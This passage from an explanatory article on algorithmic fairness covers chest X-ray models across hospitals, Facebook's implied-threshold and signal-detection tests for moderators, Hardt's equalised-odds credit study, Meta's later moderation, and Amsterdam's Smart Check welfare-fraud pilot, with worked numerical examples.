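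The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was less consistent. Across 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the correlation between a network's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was as high as 0.98, for effusion by age. It was weak in three combinations and negative in five, where networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

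One network trained on the California data to recognise "no finding" had almost the same false positive rate for women and men there, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston images, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. The gap at a new hospital is the old gap plus the difference between the changes in each group, and a developer who has data only from the first hospital can't measure that difference. Some of the change may also come from the labels, since different radiologists wrote the reports.

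Yang and colleagues found a better way to choose a network for use at other hospitals. Among networks of similar accuracy, those whose features contained the least information about patients' demographic groups had smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than those with the smallest gap at the original hospital. It is less certain why. Glocker and colleagues showed that race is about as easy to predict from the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs as from those of a disease detector, so finding demographic information in a network's features does not prove that its disease predictions rely on it.

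Accuracy can fall sharply at a new hospital too. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, found that some systems lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly identify as healthy) on outside data. Yet Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test such systems on another institution's patients.

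### Models that read images and text

Newer systems learn from images and text together and can answer questions about an X-ray or write the whole report, but they have not removed the gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested this type of model on the Boston images and found that the underdiagnosis rate for "no finding" differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis, so the earlier dispute over base rates and age applies to these results too.

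Developers have adapted the older fixes. In *AdFair-CLIP*, Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to suppress information about race and sex and reported that both fairness and accuracy improved. *FairLLaVA* (2026) applied a similar method to models that write reports. It reduced gaps between demographic groups in the Boston data and in PadChest, the Spanish collection, while keeping report quality close to that of the best existing model. Because a model that writes poor reports for everyone can look fair, the paper combines the gap and report quality in a single score.

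*Hearsay* (2026) tested models that received a description of the patient but no X-ray, as can happen when software fails to retrieve the image. The models described images they had not received and gave diagnoses anyway. These diagnoses varied with the patient's stated demographics, in directions consistent with the disparities already known from chest X-ray software. Without an image there is no correct reading, so an evaluator cannot calculate true or false positive rates and can only compare how often the model gives each diagnosis to each group, as in demographic parity.

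## Facebook's content moderation: testing the reviewers as well as the model

Software that removes comments or reads X-rays often learns from human labels, and evaluators can seldom tell how good those labels are. Social media companies face this problem on a very large scale, because the people who label posts for their software also decide which posts to remove. In March 2021, sixteen researchers at Facebook published a way to test both the software and the reviewers. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) explains it with the example of a system that removes bullying and harassment.

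In the researchers' example, reviewers decide whether a post breaks the bullying policy, and the platform removes the posts they mark as violating. A model trained on the reviewers' labels selects other posts for them to check and removes the most obvious bullying automatically. The reviewers are the raters, and the groups compared are groups of people who write posts, although the researchers note that a platform could also compare groups of readers or of people targeted by bullies.

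The researchers estimate how likely a post must be to break the policy before the system removes it, and check whether that threshold is the same for every group. They chose this as their basic test instead of equalised odds.

### Separating the rules from their application

Bakalar and colleagues sort fairness questions into three levels. At the product level, a company decides what the product is for and whose interests come first when they conflict. At the policy level, it writes rules, and may have to decide whether a ban on bullying should depend on the victim's group membership. At the implementation level, it checks whether reviewers and models apply the rules correctly and whether their errors have the intended balance for every group.

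The separation is practical because different people have to fix each kind of fault. Engineers can repair a model that misapplies a rule, but only the policy staff can change a rule that is too narrow, and leaders may need to rethink a product with the wrong goal. If engineers find no disparity in the model but users still have reason to complain, the company should look at the rule or the product.

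Statistics can settle only the implementation questions, and only with input from the other levels. The company has to list the harms that errors cause people in each group and decide how to weigh them against each other. Engineers can then measure whether the system achieves that balance.

### How sure to be before acting

Bakalar and colleagues explain the weighing with the example of a doctor who must decide which patients should have chemotherapy. The doctor can sort patients by risk but can't tell which of them have cancer. A false positive means unnecessary chemotherapy, and a false negative means an untreated cancer. Suppose the doctor, after taking advice, decides that an untreated cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy.

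| Chance of cancer in the risk category | 10% | 16% (one in six) | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women: patients / cancers | 10 / 1 | 6 / 1 | 8 / 2 | 10 / 5 |
| Women: cost of treating / not treating | 9 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 6 / 8 | 5 / 20 |
| Men: patients / cancers | 10 / 1 | 12 / 2 | 4 / 1 | 6 / 3 |
| Men: cost of treating / not treating | 9 / 4 | 10 / 8 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 12 |

Treating a category counts as one error for each person in it without cancer, and not treating it counts as four errors for each person in it with cancer. For both sexes, treatment gives the lower total only in the two highest-risk categories.

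A general formula follows from the same comparison. Let r be the probability that a case is positive, and let c be the cost of a false negative relative to a false positive. Acting on the case has an expected cost of 1 − r, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of c × r. Acting is better when

1 − r < c × r, which means r > 1 / (1 + c)

With c = 4, the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of cancer is above 20%. Bakalar and colleagues derive the same result by minimising the total cost of all decisions, FP + c × FN. Raising the cut-off slightly avoids some false positives and adds some false negatives, and at the best cut-off the resulting changes in total cost cancel out. They define the implied threshold as the probability that a case at the cut-off is positive.

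The formula does not include the base rate, so in the example the 20% threshold is best for both women and men, even though 26% of the women and 22% of the men have cancer. At that threshold the error rates are unequal, since the doctor misses 2 of the 9 cancers in women (22%) and 3 of the 7 in men (43%).

To bring the men's false negative rate down to 22% as well, the doctor would have to treat about nine of the twelve men in the one-in-six category. On average, this would catch 1.4 more cancers and give 7.2 men unnecessary chemotherapy. At four to one, the gain is worth 5.8 and the harm is 7.2, so the men as a whole would be worse off and the women no better off. Treating fewer women instead would harm the women without helping the men.

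Bakalar and colleagues allow the threshold to differ between groups in some cases. If the cancer were more aggressive in women, a missed case would do more harm, and the best threshold for women would be lower. If c were 6 for women, for example, the threshold would be 14% and the doctor would also treat women in the one-in-six category. The women's false negative rate would drop to 11% while the men's stayed at 43%. The gap in error rates would widen because the doctor had taken account of a real difference in harm.

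In medicine, both kinds of error harm the patient, but on a social media platform they mostly harm different people. Wrongly removing a post as spam hurts its author, while leaving spam up hurts readers. Authors would want almost no filtering and readers would want more, so the platform has to choose a value for c. If it decides that a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a missed piece of spam, then c is 0.1 and it should remove a post only when the chance that it is spam exceeds 91%.

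Their main rule is therefore that the implied threshold should be the same for every group if wrongful removals are equally harmful whichever group they affect, and missed violations are too. A platform that believes the harms differ between groups can set different thresholds, but Bakalar and colleagues want it to make that choice openly, at the policy or product level.

An evaluator can also infer c from a system's decisions, since c = (1 − r) / r. Suppose the doctor treated women in the two highest categories and men in the three highest. The lowest treated category has a 25% risk for women and a one-in-six risk for men, which implies that a missed cancer is 3 times as bad as unnecessary treatment for women and 5 times as bad for men. If nobody intended this difference, there may be a fault, such as a test that overestimates men's risk. But with so few risk categories, these estimates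 are imprecise. A ratio of 5 for both sexes would also justify the decisions, because at that ratio treating the one-in-six category is exactly as bad as not treating it. A reliable estimate needs cases very close to the cut-off.

### Estimating a model's threshold

If a platform removes posts that a model scores above 0.8, the implied threshold is the share of posts scoring 0.8 that actually break the policy. If that share is 80% for one group of authors and 60% for another, the platform is removing the second group's posts on weaker evidence. Comparing implied thresholds therefore checks calibration at a single score. This makes the method closer to Northpointe's defence of COMPAS than to ProPublica's criticism, and the impossibility theorems explain why it conflicts with equal error rates.

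Few posts score exactly 0.8, so an evaluator has to use posts with similar scores. Averaging them gives a biased answer, because bullying is rare and low scores are more common than high ones. For example, a sample might contain 300 posts that score 0.75, of which 225 are violating, and 100 that score 0.85, of which 85 are violating. Across all 400 posts, 77.5% are violating, but a straight line through the two groups' violation rates gives a better estimate of 80% at a score of 0.8.

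Bakalar and colleagues fit such a line by weighted regression, where Y is 1 for a violating post and 0 for any other, s is the score and t is the decision threshold:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × (s − t) + error

Each post whose score s is within a distance d of the threshold t gets the weight [1 − (|s − t| / d)³]³, which is 1 at the threshold and falls to 0 at the edges. Posts further away don't count. The intercept β₀ is the estimated share of violating posts at the threshold, and the researchers test whether it differs between groups by a statistically significant amount.

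### Objections to equalised odds

Bakalar and colleagues give several reasons for not making equal error rates their baseline. Suppose group A's authors post more bullying than group B's. With the same implied threshold for both, group A will usually have a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. To equalise the rates, the platform has to demand stronger evidence before removing A's posts and accept weaker evidence before removing B's. By the formula, this minimises harm only if a missed violation from group A matters less than one from group B. Their complaint is that the platform would be making this judgement as a side effect of the metric, without ever having decided on it. (They acknowledge that some unusual score distributions would reverse the direction, but had not seen these in practice.)

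They also object that error rates depend on easy cases. Most posts are so obviously harmless, like a birthday greeting, that no system would remove them, but they still count in the denominator of the false positive rate. In the comment filter example, the filter wrongly flagged 90 of group B's 900 harmless comments, or 10%. If group B's authors also posted 900 birthday greetings and the filter left them all up, the rate would fall to 5%, although the filter treated every doubtful comment as before. The 5% is still an accurate average for group B's harmless comments, and is misleading only as evidence of how strictly the filter judges that group.

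Their remaining objection is that people could exploit a system that equalises false negative rates by posting violations that are easy to catch. Suppose the filter misses 60 of group A's 300 violating comments, a rate of 20%, and the platform requires the same rate for group B. Some members of group A then post 300 crude insults, all of which the filter catches. Group A's false negative rate falls to 60/600, or 10%. To restore it to 20%, the platform would have to let through 120 violating comments in total. If the filter still caught every crude insult, all 120 would come from the original 300 comments, so 40% of the originals would stay up. The researchers describe this as a hypothetical risk and give no example of it happening.

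### Testing the reviewers

Most of these objections also apply to human reviewers, but reviewers' thresholds are harder to measure. A model's score shows which posts were close to the cut-off, while a reviewer records only whether a post is violating. Facebook's method therefore has an expert in applying the written policy label a sample of posts again, and treats the expert's label as correct. It then infers the reviewers' thresholds from the two sets of labels.

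The inference relies on signal detection theory, a model of decision-making developed in the 1940s and 1950s and since applied to radar operators, doctors and police officers. The theory represents a reviewer's impression of how bad a post is as a number, called the signal. The reviewer marks the post as violating if the signal exceeds a personal cut-off, t. The model describes behaviour, and reviewers are not expected to be able to state the signal as a number.

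The model assumes that signals from harmless posts follow a bell curve centred on 0, and that signals from violating posts follow a curve of the same width centred on d′ ("d-prime"). The distance d′ measures how easily the reviewers can tell the two kinds of post apart. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

FPR = 1 − Φ(t)

FNR = Φ(t − d′)

An evaluator who knows the two error rates can solve these equations, with Φ⁻¹ as the reverse of Φ:

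t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

The cut-off t is on the scale of the signal, so it has to be converted into a probability. Bayes' rule does this, where p is the group's base rate:

implied threshold = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)/p × e^(−t × d′ + d′²/2))

The term with the exponent is the height of the harmless curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the violating curve there. Multiplying it by (1 − p)/p, the number of harmless posts per violating post, gives the ratio of harmless to violating posts at the cut-off, which is also the reviewers' implied value of c.

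Suppose that reviewers, not a filter, judged the comments from groups A and B, and that the experts found 30% of A's comments and 10% of B's to be violating. The reviewers catch 80% of the violating comments in each group and wrongly remove 10% of the harmless ones, so they satisfy equalised odds exactly. For both groups, t is 1.28, d′ is 2.12 and the exponential term is 0.63. At the cut-off, there are therefore about 1.5 harmless comments for each violating one in group A (0.63 × 7/3) and about 5.6 in group B (0.63 × 9).

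The implied threshold is therefore 41% for group A and 15% for group B. The reviewers remove a comment by a group B author with a 15% chance of breaking the rules, but leave up a comment by a group A author with a 40% chance. They act as if a missed violation were 5.6 times as bad as a wrongful removal in group B, but 1.5 times as bad in group A.

The reviewers could use the same implied threshold for both groups by moving their cut-offs. The figures below assume that the platform has set c at 3 (a threshold of 25%) and that the reviewers remain equally good at telling the two kinds of comment apart.

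| | Equal error rates: A / B | Equal implied thresholds: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Implied threshold | 41% / 15% | 25% / 25% |
| True positive rate | 80% / 80% | 88% / 71% |
| False positive rate | 10% / 10% | 17% / 6% |
| Harmless comments removed | 70 / 90 | 121 / 51 |
| Violating comments left up | 60 / 20 | 36 / 29 |

Equal thresholds reduce missed violations from 80 to 65 and increase wrongful removals from 160 to 172. With each missed violation counted three times as much as a wrongful removal, total harm falls from 400 to 367. But the false positive rate for group A is now three times the rate for group B. An author in group A who never breaks the rules is more likely to lose a comment than one in group B, because other people in group A break them more often and the reviewers can't always tell which comments are violations. ProPublica made the same kind of complaint on behalf of defendants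 in Broward County.

Easy cases still distort the method's estimates somewhat, because it starts from error rates. If group B also posts the 900 birthday greetings, and the reviewers judge them all correctly, the false positive rate halves to 5% and the base rate drops to about 5%. The estimated implied threshold for group B falls from 15% to 13%, even though the reviewers have not changed their standard. This error is much smaller than the one in the false positive rate, and it arises because the harmless comments no longer form a single bell curve. Bakalar and colleagues warn that the model fails when posts fall into three types, such as obviously violating, obviously harmless and ambiguous. They kept the simple version so that Facebook could use it on many labelling tasks.

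Low values of d′ are also hard to interpret. The posts in one group may themselves be difficult to judge, the reviewers may not understand the group's language, or they may care so little about mistakes in that group that they rush. Rushing does not necessarily shift the balance between the two kinds of error, so comparing implied thresholds could miss this form of bias. The researchers suggest extending the method to include how long reviewers take, but they had not yet done so.

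When a test finds a difference, they recommend finding its cause before changing anything. A few reviewers may be too strict or too lenient, and psychologists have found that incentives can change the cut-off people use. If most reviewers have the same problem, the company should look at its guidelines and whom it hires.

### The case for equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues designed equalised odds to address a different question, who should bear the burden when a system predicts badly for some people. To choose each group's cut-off, they plot the group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible cut-off. Equalised odds requires all groups to be at the same point on this plot. Often the groups' curves meet only at useless points, such as the one where nobody is approved, and then the decision-maker has to add randomness that makes decisions about the better-predicted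 group less accurate.

For example, suppose a filter has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% for group A, but 70% and 20% for group B. To give group A the same rates as B, the platform could ignore a random 24% of the filter's flags on A's comments and remove a random 14% of A's unflagged comments. If the filter produces scores, the platform can instead set two cut-offs for each group and leave to chance only the cases that fall between them. Equal opportunity needs no randomness, because one cut-off per group is enough to match the true positive rates.

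Hardt and colleagues tested the method on a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups. A positive outcome meant not falling 90 days behind on any debt over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed that lending at a given score is profitable only if at least 82% of borrowers with that score would have this outcome. Under this assumption, a loan to someone who defaults costs the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away someone who would repay.

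| Rule | How the lender sets cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% repay | 100% |
| Race blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% repay overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of each group's repayers qualifies | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | The same shares of repayers and of defaulters qualify in each group | 80.2% |
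| Demographic parity | The same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

The lender who maximises profit follows the Facebook researchers' rule. In their notation, c is 18/82, or 0.22, and 1 / (1 + c) is 82% for every group. The last column therefore shows what each fairness criterion costs compared with equal implied thresholds. These percentages would be different for an actual loan book, because default on any debt is much more common than default on one new loan (18% compared with about 2% at a score of 620). Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because it makes the differences between criteria easier to see.

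Under the two most profitable rules, Black people who would repay found it significantly harder to get a loan than others who would repay. Demographic parity reversed this. The scores predicted repayment better for white people, the majority, than for any minority group. Equalised odds therefore required the lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group whose repayment was hardest to predict. It also made loans slightly harder to get for people of every race who would repay.

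Hardt and colleagues regard this loss of profit as useful pressure on a lender who might otherwise decide that better prediction for a small group isn't worth the expense. Equalised odds applies more pressure than equal opportunity because poor prediction for a small group limits how well the lender can do with everyone else.

Comparing implied thresholds can miss the kind of neglect they have in mind. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 comments, 200 of them violating, and the filter removes anything that scores 0.5 or more. In one group, 200 comments score 0.9, 20 score 0.5 and the rest score close to 0. In the other group, which writes in a dialect the filter handles poorly, 20 comments score 0.5 and the rest score about 0.19. The scores can be calibrated in both groups, and the implied threshold is 50% in both. But the filter catches 190 of the 200 violating comments in the first group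 and only 10 in the second, a gap that equalised odds would expose.

The incentive argument is stronger when the extra errors hurt the decision-maker. When a lender satisfies equalised odds by making worse decisions, much of the loss comes out of its own profits. When a platform does so, some users lose harmless posts and others see more abuse, so the company may feel little pressure to improve its model. Bakalar and colleagues' objection is therefore more persuasive for moderation and medicine than for lending. Both teams prefer better data to adjusted cut-offs, and Hardt and colleagues recommend their adjustment only when the decision-maker can no longer invest in better features and more data.

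Separate cut-offs are also difficult in practice, because the platform must know each author's group when it makes a decision. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) describes a production model at Google whose researchers aimed for equal opportunity but ruled out separate cut-offs for this reason. They changed how they trained the model, and found that using a larger one could also improve fairness. Facebook's method requires this information only for the posts in the test, but Bakalar and colleagues report that even this was sometimes impossible to get, because platforms rarely collect data on race, religion or sexual orientation.

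### Who sets the costs and who checks the expert

Facebook's rule is only as fair as the costs the company puts into it. Bakalar and colleagues accept that a company may set c according to its own goals, and compare this to an umbrella maker caring more about rain than about cancer. The paper uses invented figures throughout, so it doesn't disclose what value of c Facebook used for any policy or whether its reviewers passed the test. An outsider could not tell whether the chosen ratio suited Facebook's users or its business.

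*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), an MIT Technology Review article, describes staff using a definition of fairness that the company's own specialists later advised against. Under the documentation for Fairness Flow, Facebook's internal toolkit for fairness tests, a fair misinformation model need not affect conservatives and liberals equally. If one side posted more misinformation, the model should flag more of its posts. But members of the policy team led by Joel Kaplan, a Facebook vice president, had been requiring that models not affect conservatives more than liberals. According to a former researcher, they once blocked a medical misinformation detector because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The researcher thought the changes they demanded would have made it useless.

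Kaplan's spokesperson denied a pattern of such behaviour and declined to comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models. Hao notes that many of the incidents happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow. The policy team demanded something close to demographic parity, so the story supports the researchers' case against that metric. However, separating policy from implementation would not by itself have restrained the team. Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit that studies technology companies, summarised Facebook's attitude to Hao as "We'll make up the terms and then we'll follow them."

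Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI* (2021) acknowledges that expert labels can also be biased, and explains that the method looks only for biases introduced by ordinary reviewers. If experts and reviewers misread the same dialect, the test can't detect it, just as a comment filter can pass a test against the biased labels it learned from. In the example, experts agreed that 41% of group A's borderline comments were violating. If the experts were wrong about a quarter of those, the true figure would be about 31%, and the reviewers would be stricter with group A than the test indicated.

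Experts also judge posts against the policy as written. If the policy bans an expression that one group uses harmlessly, everyone would label those posts consistently, and equal implied thresholds would show only that the reviewers had applied the policy evenly.

### What Meta has published since

The Fairness Flow post, published later in March 2021, confirmed that Facebook used signal detection theory to compare reviewers' standards across groups, and that Instagram teams were using the toolkit to test their moderation models. The toolkit was optional, although the company aimed to require fairness assessments eventually. VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook’s anti-bias tool is completely insufficient* describes the post as a reply to the claim that Facebook's fairness team was irrelevant to the platform's larger problems.

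The company renamed itself Meta in October 2021, and its next publications on fairness were mostly about the missing data on race. Meta (2021) planned to estimate the racial make-up of groups of users from surnames and postcodes, and to run voluntary surveys with encrypted answers. *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (Meta, 2022) announced such a survey on Instagram. Meta (2023) described a system for housing advertisements that measures who sees an advertisement and adjusts its delivery until the audience more closely matches the eligible population. This resembles demographic parity, which the 2021 paper had rejected for moderation. None of these publications gives moderation error rates or implied thresholds by group.

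Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review how it had moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts from Israel and Palestine, and BSR finished in April 2022. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, quotes BSR's finding that Meta's systems proactively detected potentially violating Arabic posts at significantly higher rates than Hebrew ones. BSR also found errors in the models for Palestinian Arabic. According to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, BSR concluded that Meta had removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew, largely because it had no Hebrew model. Detection rates alone can't prove bias, since violations might be more common in one language. Without a Hebrew model, nobody could compare the models' implied thresholds in the two languages. But the signal detection method needs no model scores, so Meta could have used it to compare its human reviewers' thresholds in the two languages,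 given expert labels for a sample of posts.

Meta has since moved more of its moderation to AI. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI already did half of the company's content review in June, and that Meta expected the share to grow by the end of the year. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only if it consistently performs better than existing methods. Meta lists fairness among the qualities it evaluates, but does not define the term or publish results by group. The 2021 method would suit this comparison, since the experienced reviewers' decisions could serve as the expert labels.

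Complaints of uneven treatment have continued. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta restricted the accounts of Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the No Kings coalition and a US Senate candidate in Florida, and blamed errors in its systems each time. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites employees who told the Guardian that the AI struggles with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations.

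Overall accuracy can improve while accuracy for one group gets worse. Suppose human reviewers made 900 mistakes on English posts and 100 on posts in other languages, and an AI system made 720 and 150 on the same posts. Total mistakes would fall by 13%, from 1,000 to 870, but mistakes on posts in other languages would rise by 50%.

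## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: from test results to a live pilot

Facebook could ask an expert to relabel any post, including those its reviewers had left up. Checking a welfare application is harder because it means investigating the applicant. From 2019 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to choose which applications for social assistance its staff should investigate, and tried hard to make it fair. The city stopped the project in 2023, after a live pilot in which the model's errors fell on different groups than they had in the tests.

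Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents claiming childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most were migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists its code and documents. Privacy law prevented it from sharing its records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself, and the findings rest on the totals it supplied. When the city repeated parts of its analysis, some figures differed from those it had reported earlier, though not enough to change the substance.

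### What the model predicted

When someone applies for benefits in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends doubtful applications to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the first screening. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a category that includes both fraud and honest mistakes. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

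The model calculated a score from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 sent the application for a further check. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city explains that one enforcement employee would decide whether the flag was justified, another would investigate, and a third would rule on the application.

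The reference labels came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these had the label "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Each label recorded an official's judgement of someone the city had already investigated, and the city admitted the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that the model could learn any bias in those judgements.

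### Which errors to share equally

Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told journalists that more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. In those cases, he said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people". The city therefore concentrated on false positives, comparing groups by characteristics such as sex, age and nationality.

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model. The last row below follows from the other four.

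| Original model | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged / all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged / all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged / all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged / applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| True positive rate | Rightly flagged / applicants who needed investigation | 44% | 59% |

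The model's false discovery rate, which is one minus precision, was slightly lower for non-Dutch applicants, so its flags were more reliable for them. On the other measures, non-Dutch applicants were flagged more often, both correctly and incorrectly, so the model failed both conditions of equalised odds. The same figures imply base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

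The city chose to equalise the false positive share so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate because that metric reflects the efficiency of the model's predictions more than their overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, which is the proportion of people who need investigating. If two groups have the same share, the group with the higher base rate therefore has the higher false positive rate. Had the share been 13.7% in both groups, the false positive rate would have been 34% (13.7 / 40.3) for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have been about 30% more likely to be investigated than a Dutch applicant who did not need it.

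### Reweighting the old cases

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the MIT Technology Review article, adds that men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

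The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers' errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the original model's pattern. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct it, the developers changed how much each old case counted in training. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the training data were investigation-worthy. Counting each investigation-worthy Western case 1.25 times and each non-Western one 0.83 times makes both totals 50. Reversing the weights for the remaining cases makes those totals 50 as well, so the weighted data has no link between nationality and the label. The model never received nationality as an input, so the new weights could only change how it treated facts that tend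 to go with nationality, which would also change the score of anyone else who shared those facts.

After the change, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, a conflict between metrics also seen in COMPAS. The correction did not help men. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened this gap, which the city had not looked for.

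Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned in a letter that equalising errors for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off, and that fixing this could in turn leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off, where nobody would be likely to notice. But in internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," said Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot.

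### The pilot reverses the pattern

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 (accounts differ on the months). It covered nearly 1,600 live applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation.

| More likely to be wrongly flagged | Caseworkers | Original model, tested | Reweighted model, tested | Reweighted model, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
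| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The live model's errors were therefore biased in the same direction as the caseworkers'. It also flagged more applications than the old process, although it was meant to flag fewer, and Lighthouse Reports found that its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model apparently performed better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, and part of the problem may be how the model was compared with the old method. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Pulitzer Center, however, describes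 a human reviewing each application alongside the model.

The test and pilot results differ less on bias than they appear to. If the 1,600 applicants had been half women and half men, and the model had wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The pilot may have been too small to establish which group the model disadvantaged.

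The model had also learned from a different group of people than it scored in the pilot. Its training data covered people the city had already investigated, half of whom had the positive label, but it then had to score everyone who applied. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of live applicants needed investigating, the starting odds would be 7 to 93 instead of even, and the same score would mean odds of 1.27 × 7/93, or 0.096 to 1, a chance of about 9%. In the Facebook researchers' terms, the city would have been treating a missed error as ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which it is unlikely to have intended. The calculation is rough because the 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but it fits Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that the threshold was too low.

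A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the bias. The bias may have reversed because the correction was too strong. The developers had chosen weights to cancel a link between nationality and the label among people already under investigation. If that link was weaker among applicants in general, the same weights would have lowered non-Dutch applicants' scores too much relative to those of Dutch applicants.

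### Labels only for the people investigated

Flagged applicants are investigated, and the result becomes a reference label, but most other applicants never get one. Caseworkers in the pilot could still refer unflagged applications, but those are not a random selection either. Suppose 1,000 people apply in each of two groups, and 100 in each group have made errors. In both groups, the model flags 60 of the 100 applicants with errors and 90 of the 900 without. Its true positive rate is 60% and its false positive rate is 10% in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds.

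Suppose an evaluator has labels only for people whom caseworkers chose to investigate. In group A, the caseworkers mostly chose applicants with the kind of file the model flags, while in group B they chose a wider range of applicants.

| Applicants with no errors | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | 900 |
| Flagged by the model | 90 | 90 |
| **Actual false positive rate** | **10%** | **10%** |
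| Investigated by caseworkers | 60 | 150 |
| Investigated and flagged by the model | 30 | 30 |
| **Measured false positive rate** | **50%** | **20%** |

The measured rates are far too high, and they differ by 30 percentage points even though the model treats the groups identically. The 26% and 44% in Lighthouse Reports' table may be distorted in the same way, since base rates of 47% and 60% look like those of people under investigation, not ordinary applicants.

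Using only the people the model flags is worse. Every applicant without errors in that set is a false positive, so the measured false positive rate is 100% for both groups. If the evaluator instead assumes that everyone the model didn't flag had made no errors, the false positive rate is 90/940, or 9.6%, which is nearly right. But this counts the 40 people whose errors the model missed as having made none, so the true positive rate becomes 100%.

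The city's chosen measure, the false positive share, avoids the problem because it depends only on the number of wrongly flagged people and the size of the group. Here it is correctly 9% in both groups. It doesn't measure whether the model misses errors more often in one group than in another.

### The objection to having a model at all

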